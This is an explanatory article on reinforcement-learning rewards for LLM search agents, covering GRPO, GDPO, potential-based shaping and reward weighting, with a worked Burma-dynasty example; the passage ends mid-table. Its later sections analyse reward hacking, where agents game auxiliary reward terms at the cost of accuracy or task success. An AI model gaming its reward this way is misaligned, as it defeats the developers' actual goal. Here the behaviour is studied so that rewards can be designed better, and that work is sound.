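# Training search agents with several reward terms: planning, retrieval and reliable tool use

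## How a language model is trained to plan and search

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and calling a search engine or another knowledge tool, such as one that queries a knowledge graph (a database of entities and the relations between them). The model decides whether to search, what to search for, and whether the results are good enough to stop. It has much less to decide in the older technique of retrieval-augmented generation, where a fixed program searches once with the user's question and adds a few documents to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

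Developers first used elaborate prompts to get models to plan and search, and then fine-tuned them on example searches to imitate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the more recent turn to reinforcement learning. The model makes its own attempts at a question, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the better-graded behaviour more likely. This means developers don't have to write out the ideal search, but they do have to write the scoring rule, and much research since 2025 is about what to put in it. The simplest rule rewards only a correct final answer. Many developers add further reward terms, which are separate scores for things like the plan, the documents found, the number of searches or the layout of the output, and combine them into a composite reward.

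### One question through a search agent

"Which dynasty did the father of Burma's 1171–1174 monarch belong to?" is a multi-hop question, meaning that the answer needs several facts, usually from different documents. The agent has to find the monarch, then the father, then the father's dynasty, and it cannot word the second search properly until the first has returned a name.

Most agents in this literature work through such a question in a format close to that of *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The model writes its reasoning between one pair of text markers and, when it lacks a fact, writes a query between another pair. When the model closes a query, a program pauses it, runs the search, inserts the top results into the transcript and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer between answer markers or reaches its limit on actions, which was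 four in Search-R1. *BRIDGE* (September 2026) still uses this format. Some developers also ask the model for a plan. In *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the model lists ordered sub-questions before it searches, and after each search it writes a short summary of what it found for use in the next step.

A clean trajectory for the Burma question (a trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt) would run as follows.

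1. Plan: identify the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174; identify that monarch's father; find the father's dynasty.
2. Query: "king of Burma 1171 to 1174". The search engine returns an entry on Naratheinkha, whose reign ended in assassination in 1174. Summary: the monarch is Naratheinkha.
3. Query: "Naratheinkha father". The returned text describes Naratheinkha as the eldest son of Narathu. Summary: the father is Narathu.
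4. Query: "Narathu dynasty". The returned text describes Narathu as a king of the Pagan dynasty who reigned from 1167 to 1171.
5. Answer: Pagan dynasty.

An agent with a good plan can still write bad queries. "King of Burma 1171" seems reasonable for the first step, but it fits two people, because Narathu died and Naratheinkha took the throne that year. Later queries can also depart from the plan. The entry on Narathu includes a vivid story about assassins from Pateikkaya, a kingdom to the west, and an agent that has just read it may well search for Pateikkaya next. The plan is still at the top of the transcript, but nothing in the loop forces the agent to return to it.

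Trained agents do fail in roughly these ways. *Search and Refine During Think* (2025), which introduced an agent called AutoRefine, gives an example much like the Burma question: when did the father of Alexander of Masovia die? Search-R1 and a similar agent, ReSearch, both searched for "Alexander Of Masovia's father date of death" and got back an entry on Alexander, which gave Alexander's own dates and named his father as Siemowit IV. Both stopped there and answered "1400", the year of Alexander's birth. AutoRefine's first query was nearly identical and returned the same entry, but AutoRefine then wrote down the father's name and searched again with it. The reasoning Search-R1 wrote before its query was also incoherent, although the query itself was readable. AutoRefine's developers picked this example, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures happen.

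Qian and colleagues describe a case of drift. Asked which club the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or played for in 2012, an agent without a plan put the award and the club into one query. The search engine returned pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards, and the agent answered with a player, Lionel Messi, instead of a club. An agent with a two-step plan first found the winner, Kaká, and then his club, Real Madrid.

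A correct answer is weak evidence that an agent's queries were good, because sloppy queries sometimes work. In a trace from *BRIDGE*, the agent faced a question about the first king of the longest Chinese dynasty and sent the entire question to the search engine as a single query. The results happened to include both the fact that the Zhou dynasty lasted longest and the name of its founder. In one of the planned traces in *Plan Before Search*, the agent needed the name of the explorer Fridtjof Nansen's ship and asked which ship he used while crossing the interior of Greenland. The search engine returned the *Fram*, even though that journey was overland.

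In *GlobalRAG*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) counted agents' failures across five multi-hop benchmarks. Most errors came from agents that never retrieved a document containing the answer. The paper traced over 94% of those cases to one of two causes: the agent had no coherent breakdown of the question, or its searches and reasoning drifted from the breakdown it had. The high share is unsurprising because the categories are so broad, and the paper goes on to propose a reward for each. Still, the count suggests that agents have more trouble deciding what to look for than reading what they retrieve.

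### From a score to an update

Training starts with a way to grade answers. Exact match (EM) gives 1 if the answer is identical to the reference after minor clean-up, such as ignoring capital letters and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the reference is "Pagan dynasty" and the agent writes "Pagan", EM is 0 and F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. "Bagan", the modern spelling, scores 0 on both unless the benchmark lists it as an alternative.

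A score alone does not show whether an attempt was good for that question. One correct answer in a hundred tries at a hard question is more informative than one more correct answer to an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, handles this by comparing attempts at the same question with each other. The current model produces a group of *G* rollouts for one question, a scoring rule gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and each rollout receives an advantage:

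$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes everything the agent wrote in that rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the Burma question and the only reward is EM.

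| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Followed the plan and answered "Pagan dynasty" | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Found Naratheinkha and Narathu, then drifted and answered "Pateikkaya" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Sent the whole question as one query and answered "unknown" | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Never searched; answered "Konbaung dynasty" from memory | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.433, so the successful rollout gets 0.75 / 0.433 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433.

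In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout (a token is a word or piece of a word) receives that rollout's advantage. Training then looks at the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the model being updated and its probability under the model that produced the rollout, and tries to increase

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

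averaged over tokens and rollouts. "Clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest end of it. With ε at 0.2, which is what Jin and colleagues used, a token in rollout 1 earns nothing further once it has become 20% more likely, so one lucky attempt cannot rewrite the model in a single step. A small extra penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a fixed reference copy, usually the model as it stood before training.

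The main alternative to GRPO is an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses the same clipping but trains a second model, the critic, to predict how well an attempt is going. The critic can give different tokens different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the critic because it takes a lot of memory and is hard to train when an attempt is scored only at the end.

Search agents need one change to this process, because their transcripts contain a lot of text that the agent did not write. Retrieved documents made up 76.1% of all tokens in the training rollouts of Qian and colleagues. If training treated those tokens like the rest, most of each update would make the model better or worse at reproducing encyclopedia entries, depending on whether the rollout succeeded, which would not help it search. Developers therefore mask the retrieved text, so the agent still reads it but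 its tokens are left out of the loss, the quantity that training adjusts the model to reduce.

### Search-R1 and its single reward

Search-R1, from March 2025, is the usual starting point for this line of work, partly because its reward is simple. Jin and colleagues rewarded only EM on the final answer. They left out a format reward because the model already followed the format well enough. They also avoided a second neural network as a judge, citing the extra computation and how sensitive large-scale training is to the exact form of the reward. *ReSearch* appeared the same month with a similar approach, training with GRPO and without worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

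The main Search-R1 experiments trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, for 500 steps. The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and received three passages per query. Training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the tests covered seven benchmarks that much of the later work reuses. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mostly contain single-fact questions, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are classed as multi-hop. However, Luo and colleagues note that many HotpotQA questions need only one document. Bamboogle is small enough that its scores are noisy.

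The larger model, trained with PPO from the base version of Qwen2.5, reached an average EM of 0.431. One-shot retrieval without training reached 0.304, and the same kind of reinforcement learning without a search engine reached 0.276. The baselines used the same underlying models and, where they searched, the same retriever, so the gain probably required both the search engine and the training. The number of searches per question also rose during training, although no reward term directly rewarded searching, because searching led to correct answers, which were rewarded.

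The 3-billion-parameter results are less encouraging. The base model's average score rose from 0.270 with one-shot retrieval to 0.303, but its scores barely changed on MuSiQue (0.047 to 0.049) and Bamboogle (0.080 to 0.088). The instruction-tuned version did better on both (0.103 and 0.264). Rewarding correct answers can apparently teach a small model to use a search engine without teaching it to chain searches together.

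Jin and colleagues also ran an ablation in which they removed the mask. The larger model's average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343 and the smaller one's from 0.303 to 0.262. The smaller model scored slightly higher without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, but those scores were very low either way. The paper also compares PPO with GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs. PPO scored clearly higher with the larger base model, and GRPO scored slightly higher with the other three.

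The EM reward does not distinguish self-verification from over-search, meaning a search that adds nothing. In one trace, the question asks for the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". Search-R1 searched for the perfume, found Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. Then it searched for McComb, although it already had the full answer. Jin and colleagues interpret this third search as self-verification, but a developer who pays for every query might call it over-search.

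### Why developers wanted more than a right answer

An answer-only reward runs into trouble when success is rare. If every rollout in a group fails, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to learning apart from the small penalty for moving away from the reference model. The same happens when every rollout succeeds. For an agent that answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that a group of *G* independent attempts contains both a success and a failure is

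$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With *p* at 5% and groups of five, the size Search-R1 used for GRPO, the agent would learn from only about 23% of groups. Five percent is realistic, since one-shot retrieval with the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.8% on MuSiQue. If the 5% is an average over some questions the agent nearly always gets right and many it never does, the share of useful groups is even lower.

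One response is to skip the useless groups. Lin and colleagues describe a GRPO variant called DAPO that samples extra questions and discards those where all attempts were right or all were wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which trains models to prove theorems, similarly collects attempts with nonzero advantage until there are enough for a full update. Skipping these groups makes the updates less noisy, but the agent still learns nothing from the questions it always fails, which are presumably the ones where it has most to learn.

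The four Burma rollouts show a different problem, that of deciding which steps of a trajectory deserve reward or blame (credit assignment). Rollout 2 found the right king and father and went wrong only at the end, but it gets −0.58, the same as rollout 4, which never searched. Training therefore makes rollout 2's two good queries less likely along with its bad one. With enough rollouts this partly averages out, because good queries appear more often in successful attempts, but the averaging helps less when successes are scarce.

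Conversely, EM can reward flawed reasoning on this question. An agent might mistake Narathu for the monarch of 1171–1174, look up his father, Sithu I, and still answer correctly because Sithu I also belonged to the Pagan dynasty. Or it might read in the first search result that Naratheinkha was a Pagan king, assume his father was too, and skip the remaining hops. Both attempts earn full marks, so training encourages both habits.

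Process rewards, which score individual steps, are meant to help with these problems. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores the end of each reasoning step, normalises those scores across the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The query that found Narathu could then earn some reward even though the attempt failed, but someone has to decide what makes a step good.

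### The families of reward term

Papers differ in how they score an agent's plan. Qian and colleagues measure the word overlap between each planned sub-question and the agent's reasoning at that step. This rewards following the plan but does not directly check whether the plan was good. Luo and colleagues compare the agent's plan with a reference plan from a stronger teacher model, treating both as graphs and counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) also uses a reference plan, but one written by a human, and scores how similar the two plans are in meaning. *PEARL* (2026) checks whether the plan names the right tool at each step. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) scores how well a plan covers what the user needs to know and gives credit for planned queries that do not repeat each other.

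The other families vary as well, though most reward terms for search agents fit somewhere in this table.

| Reward term | What the score is computed from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The final answer and a reference answer | EM in Jin and colleagues; F1 in Qian and colleagues |
| Format | The markers in the transcript and their order | Full credit in Qian and colleagues only if reasoning comes before every search |
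| Plan | The plan, plus a reference plan or the steps that follow it | Similarity to a human-written plan in *APEX-Searcher* |
| Evidence | The retrieved documents, or the facts the agent draws from them | Answers to sub-questions checked against references in Luo and colleagues |
| Search count | The number of tool calls, sometimes relative to a target | A small charge per search |
| Grounding | The final answer and the retrieved text | A check that some retrieved passage supports the answer |

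The last two rows cover behavior that an answer-only reward doesn't measure. With a penalty per search, the third query in the perfume example would reduce the reward. A grounding term could detect that the agent guessed the father's dynasty, provided the check requires a passage about the father rather than any passage containing the word "Pagan".

An agent can score well on any added term without searching any better. The terms can also conflict when a developer adds them up, because GRPO normalises only the total. Later controlled comparisons with Search-R1 tested whether the additions beat a well-tuned answer-only reward.

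## Formal analysis of adding reward terms together

Most developers combine reward terms in a weighted sum. Some consequences of this can be worked out arithmetically before training. GRPO adds others because it compares rollouts within a group, which can cancel a weight the developer chose.

### What a behaviour term costs in accuracy

An agent's policy, written π, is its way of acting: formally, the probability it gives to each possible next token. Let a(π) be the share of questions the policy answers correctly and b(π) its average score on some behaviour term, such as how closely its plan matches a reference plan. With a weight *w* on behaviour, training tries to raise

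$$J(\pi) = a(\pi) + w\,b(\pi)$$

Now take a second policy π′ that is less accurate but behaves better. Subtracting one composite reward from the other shows that π′ comes out ahead exactly when

$$w\,\big(b(\pi') - b(\pi)\big) > a(\pi) - a(\pi')$$

The agent earns more reward by giving up accuracy whenever the weight times the gain in behaviour score exceeds the loss in accuracy. Suppose an agent answers 40% of questions correctly with an average plan score of 0.5, and could instead answer 37% correctly with a plan score of 0.9. The loss is 0.03 and the gain is 0.4, so the less accurate policy earns more reward at any weight above 0.075. Even a weight of 0.1, which is small next to the reward of 1 for a correct answer, is enough to favour it (0.46 against 0.45).

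A penalty per search works the same way with the sign reversed. If an agent averages three searches at 42% accuracy and could make one search at 36%, searching once earns more reward when the penalty exceeds 0.03. On a multi-hop question, however, the effect also depends on how well the agent can use further searches. After its first search, the Burma agent still needs two more. At 0.03 each, the penalties total 0.06, so continuing increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than six percentage points. A competent agent easily exceeds that threshold. An agent early in training, which fails to complete the remaining steps nineteen times in twenty, gains only five points and earns more reward on average by stopping and guessing. The penalty can therefore discourage multi-step searching before the agent has learned to do it.

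In practice, a model can gain a lot of length reward for a small loss of accuracy. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, ordinary GRPO reduced the share of overlong responses from 85.6% to 2.1%, while accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. By the inequality, that trade increases the total reward at any weight on length above 0.052 / 0.835, or about 0.06. This figure is rough because the tests allowed much longer responses than training did. Such a low threshold would explain why cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong responses. The share clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25, presumably because some problems need long responses and lose more accuracy when these are shortened.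 Liu, Dong and colleagues give a different explanation, that the model maximises whichever reward is easier regardless of the weights. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, halving a weight can have almost no effect.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Reinforcement learning researchers had run into this problem by 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) provided a remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, where they proved that one family of extra rewards never changes which policy is best. Klassen (2016) uses the cyclist to introduce this result in lecture slides of the same title.

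The method gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a search agent, the state is the transcript so far, and the potential might be the share of the needed facts that the transcript contains. A step from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one (with γ = 1 they count equally). The theorem holds that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other extra reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Riding in a circle no longer pays the cyclist, because each lap returns to the same potential and the gains and losses cancel.

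The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state, and the state to contain everything that affects what happens next. Without discounting, it also requires every policy to eventually reach a final state that gives no further reward and has a potential of zero. A search agent with a limit on its actions always reaches a final state, but the zero-potential requirement is easy to overlook.

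Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the zero matters by adding up the extra rewards over an attempt of *N* steps. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive:

$$\text{shaped total} = \text{original total} + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential at the start, but it can influence where it finishes. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to prefer the ending with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops removes the problem.

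Without discounting, potential-based shaping leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Suppose the potential is the share of the three Burma facts found so far, and it drops to zero when a rollout stops. The rollout that followed its plan gains a third of a point for each of its three facts, then loses the whole point when it stops. The rollout that drifted after two facts gains two thirds and loses two thirds, and the rollout that never searched gains and loses nothing. All three shaping totals are zero. More generally, the total is −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every rollout of a question because they all start from that question. GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean, and adding a constant doesn't affect the standard deviation.

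So adding properly designed shaping to each rollout's total has no effect in basic GRPO. *PhysEDA* (2026), which applies shaping to the layout of electronic circuits, also notes that the training baseline cancels the starting potential, while the final potential still depends on the finished layout. More broadly, any reward that is the same for every member of a group has no effect in GRPO, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

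A developer who wants the facts to count will let the agent keep its thirds of a point. The drifting rollout then earns 0.67, and training favours it over the one that never searched, which is probably what the developer wanted. But the thirds are now a weighted evidence bonus, so the trade-off inequality applies to them. A term added to a rollout's total can change GRPO's update only if it differs between rollouts of the same question, and unless those differences are pure noise, they change what training rewards. The change may be harmless, because an agent that finds every fact and answers every question correctly maximises both terms, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it is.

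This argument only partly applies to per-step credit. If each token receives only the rewards that come after it, its shaping rewards add up to minus the current potential, which depends on what the agent has already written and not on what it writes next. In the simplest policy training, without clipping or division by a standard deviation, this term does not change the average direction of the update. It does change how noisy the update is, which could help if the noise falls.

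Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured how much per-step credit can change an update. They cut a model's solutions to mathematics problems into six segments, estimated the chance of success at each cut by sampling continuations from it, and credited each segment with the change in that estimate. This credit is a difference of potentials, where the potential is the chance of success. Between 86% and 95% of the size of the resulting update lay in directions that no reweighting of whole solutions could have produced, but the same was true when they shuffled the credits within each solution. In those directions, the original update aligned closely with an independent estimate of the best direction (a cosine of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the shuffled update did not (−0.01). Per-step credit can clearly change an update substantially,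 but the change is useful only if the potential is informative about the chance of success.

### When a composite reward is open to hacking

The trade-off inequality is close to the formal definition of a hackable reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

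$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

With J₁ as accuracy and J₂ as the composite reward, a pair of policies that satisfies the trade-off inequality also satisfies this definition.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that covers only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on this reward while being worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is safe only if together they are worth no more than any single room it includes.

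The results are more restrictive for larger sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set contains all small variations on some policy, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank the policies in that region identically or if one of them is constant there. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and when two linear functions point in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The set of all policies that give every action some probability meets the condition. Language models normally give every token some probability, so something similar probably holds for them, although the result assumes a finite environment and a real network cannot represent every policy. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the result covers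 those too.

Skalse and colleagues count a proxy reward as hackable if any change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward, even a change that training would never find, and they write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". For any finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions exists, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, may suit search agents better. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, and counts that proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If an agent starts at 27% accuracy, would reach 43% with an answer-only reward and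 reaches 40% with a composite one, the composite reward is hackable under the strict definition. It is not hackable under the looser one if the starting agent is the reference policy and 40% is the accuracy of the policy that maximises the composite reward.

Both definitions also require someone to specify the true reward. When an agent gives up three points of accuracy to save two searches per question, the company that trained it loses nothing if it really would accept that trade, but does lose something if it chose the weight because training ran smoothly.

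### What GRPO does to a weighted sum

The inequality shows which policy has the higher reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, so it does not optimize that reward directly, and the division can cancel the weight entirely.

Suppose a composite reward subtracts a penalty *c* for each search, and every rollout in a group answers the question wrong. The answer term is zero for all of them, so each reward is −*c* times the number of searches. The group's standard deviation is also proportional to *c*, so *c* cancels when the advantages are normalized. If four rollouts made one, two, three and four searches, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.0005. With an answer-only reward, all the advantages would be zero, but any search penalty trains the agent at full strength to search less, even though it may well have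 failed because it searched too little.

At the 5% success rate and group size of five considered earlier, every attempt fails in about 77% of groups. In most of these groups, a reward term with a small weight would determine the entire training signal, though a developer might expect it to act only as a tie-breaker.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, states this cancellation as a proposition and tests it on agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulator. At each step the agent predicted its next observation and earned an extra reward equal to a weight times the change in its prediction score since the previous step. These rewards mostly cancel each other over an attempt, so with a weight of 0.1 they could add at most 0.1 to the total, compared with 10 for completing the task. Runs with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed to success rates of 0% or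 1%, while the agents predicted their observations almost perfectly. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of an agent trained without the extra reward.

The small total gave no protection because Wang's software never used it. The software normalised individual steps instead, pooling up to 200 of them from a group. The potential also scored the agent's own predictions, which the shaping theorem does not allow. Household tasks are quite different from web search, but the algebra does not depend on the task.

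Skipping useless groups, as DAPO does, may not avoid this, because it depends on which score the software uses to decide that a group is useless. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) warns that if the software checks the composite score instead of the answer score, a group whose answers are all wrong but whose search counts differ looks informative and passes the filter.

### Normalising each term separately

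GRPO can also fail to distinguish doing well on one term from doing well on several. Liu, Dong and colleagues illustrate this with two rollouts and two terms that each score 0 or 1, such as correctness and format. With two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation keeps the sign of the difference between their total rewards but discards its size. A rollout that scores higher on both terms therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores higher on one term and ties on the other.

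Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each term within the group first and adds up the results afterwards:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1}, \ldots, r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1}, \ldots, r_{k,G})}$$

Here *r* with subscripts *k* and *i* is the score of rollout *i* on term *k*. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of terms. Without that step, some of the developers' runs failed to converge.

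| Rollout 1 (answer, format) | Rollout 2 (answer, format) | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(These figures divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, as Liu, Dong and colleagues do. Dividing by G, as in the earlier examples, turns 0.71 into 1.)

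A group of only two rollouts makes GRPO look worse than it usually is. In a group with totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2, GRPO ranks the rollout with a total of 2 above the one with a total of 1. GDPO also fails to separate some rollouts, as the last row of the table shows. With equal weights, both methods give zero to all three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one term and 0, 0, 1 on the other, although Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO would separate them. Each score on the second term is one minus the score on the first, so each rollout's two normalised values add up to zero.

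GDPO applies the weights after normalising, which is a more useful property for search agents. In a group where every answer is wrong, a search penalty with a weight of 0.1 therefore contributes a tenth of what it would with a weight of 1.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They trained on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. One reward term was 0 or 1 depending on format, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 depending on whether the model named the right tools and filled in the right parameters. They evaluated the models on the third version of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard and averaged the results over five training runs.

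| Model and training | Average accuracy | Multi-turn accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.88% | 0.12% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 2.04% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without division by std | 29.26% | 1.47% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 2.50% | 80.66% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.90% | 1.38% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 3.14% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 4.59% | 82.23% |

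GDPO's advantage is consistent but modest. The experiment provides very little evidence about multi-step tool use, because every model solved fewer than 5% of the multi-turn tasks.

The result without dividing by the standard deviation seems to contradict Wang, who fixed training by removing the same division. The difference is probably due to scale, because a term's raw size matters again without the division. Wang's extra reward was tiny, so it stopped dominating. In the tool-calling experiment, the format term had a range of 1 and the correctness term a range of 6, so the format term may have had too little influence. A developer who removes the division has to balance the terms' sizes by hand.

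GDPO has since reached search agents. In *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called MultiSearch, which sends three queries at once and then writes a merged summary of what they returned. The answer term is F1. The agent gets a bonus of 0.1 if it averages more than two queries per step and another 0.1 if the reference answer appears in one of its summaries, but only when F1 is above zero. On the seven benchmarks that Jin and colleagues used for Search-R1, GDPO beat GRPO with all four starting models:

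| Starting model | GRPO, average EM | GDPO, average EM |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.403 | 0.422 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.384 | 0.416 |
| 7B base | 0.403 | 0.445 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.400 | 0.422 |

Under GRPO, the bonus for multiple queries rose quickly while the answer and summary rewards lagged behind. An ablation on the instruction-tuned 3B model suggests that the bonuses may have hurt performance under GRPO. The agent trained with GDPO without either bonus, but with the same parallel queries and summaries, scored 0.397, compared with 0.416 with both bonuses under GDPO and 0.384 with both under GRPO. The comparison is imperfect because GDPO also includes the batch rescaling, and Liu, Mao and colleagues report averages of three runs without the variation between them.

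The size of the bonuses, 0.1, has no effect under GDPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Each bonus therefore counts as much as the answer unless the separate weights make it count less. "F1 above zero" is also a loose test of correctness. For the Burma question, the wrong answer "Konbaung dynasty" scores 0.5 because it shares the word "dynasty" with the reference, so it qualifies for both bonuses.

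The formula for separate normalisation enlarges trivial differences. Suppose one of four Burma rollouts answers correctly, and a minor layout score comes out at 0.90 for that rollout, 1.00 for a second and 0.95 for the other two. With each term normalised separately (dividing by four to compute the variance), the first rollout gets +1.73 for its correct answer and −1.41 for its slightly untidier layout, a total of +0.32. The second gets −0.58 for its wrong answer and +1.41 for its layout, a total of +0.83. A wrong answer therefore ranks first because its layout score is 0.10 higher. A plain sum under GRPO would rank the correct answer first, with totals of 1.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95. The numbers follow an example in *SAW* by He, Bi and colleagues (2026), who argue that the danger grows during training because an agent's scores on a term bunch together as it masters that term, and GDPO then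 enlarges mostly noise. GDPO has also failed outright in at least one recorded training run.

### Four rules for combining terms

Developers can also change how they combine the terms into a reward. Let *a* be a rollout's answer score and *b* its score on an auxiliary term. The simplest rule is the sum *a* + *wb*, where *w* is the auxiliary term's weight. Agents have gamed this rule in practice.

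A second rule multiplies the auxiliary term by correctness, so the reward is *a*(1 + *wb*). With exact match, this is the same as gating, because the agent receives the auxiliary term only if the answer is right. MultiSearch uses a version of this rule, as does LexiHorizon for its search bonus. The opposite rule gives *a* when the answer scores above zero and *wb* only when it scores zero, so the auxiliary term provides information when the answer term provides none. At least one reward for planning works this way.

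The last rule, which He et al. call Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), still adds the terms together but changes their weights during training. At each training step, it computes every term's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across the batch divided by the mean) and weights each term in proportion to it. A term gets little weight when all rollouts score about the same on it.

Four rollouts of the Burma question show how the rules differ. *a* is F1, *b* is the share of the three needed facts the agent found, and *w* is 0.6. The SAW row uses weights of 0.58 on the answer and 0.42 on the facts, calculated as if the group were the whole batch. GRPO advantages are in parentheses.

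| Rule | "Pagan dynasty", 1 fact found (a = 1, b = 0.33) | "Pagan", 3 facts found (a = 0.67, b = 1) | "Pateikkaya", 2 facts found (a = 0, b = 0.67) | "Konbaung", never searched (a = 0, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.20 (+0.90) | 1.27 (+1.03) | 0.40 (−0.59) | 0 (−1.34) |
| Multiplied by correctness | 1.20 (+1.11) | 1.07 (+0.88) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Auxiliary term only at zero | 1.00 (+1.32) | 0.67 (+0.41) | 0.40 (−0.32) | 0 (−1.41) |
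| SAW | 0.72 (+0.82) | 0.81 (+1.08) | 0.28 (−0.53) | 0 (−1.37) |

The plain sum and SAW both rank the well-researched "Pagan" above the full answer, which came from one fact and a guess. A developer who cares about grounding might like that ranking. Multiplication penalizes the rollout that drifted to Pateikkaya after two good searches as much as the one that never searched. Process rewards were supposed to solve this credit assignment problem.

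The general behaviour of the rules under GRPO is as follows.

| Rule | If every answer in the group is wrong | Penalties on wrong answers | Can a worse answer outrank a better one? |
|---|---|---|---|
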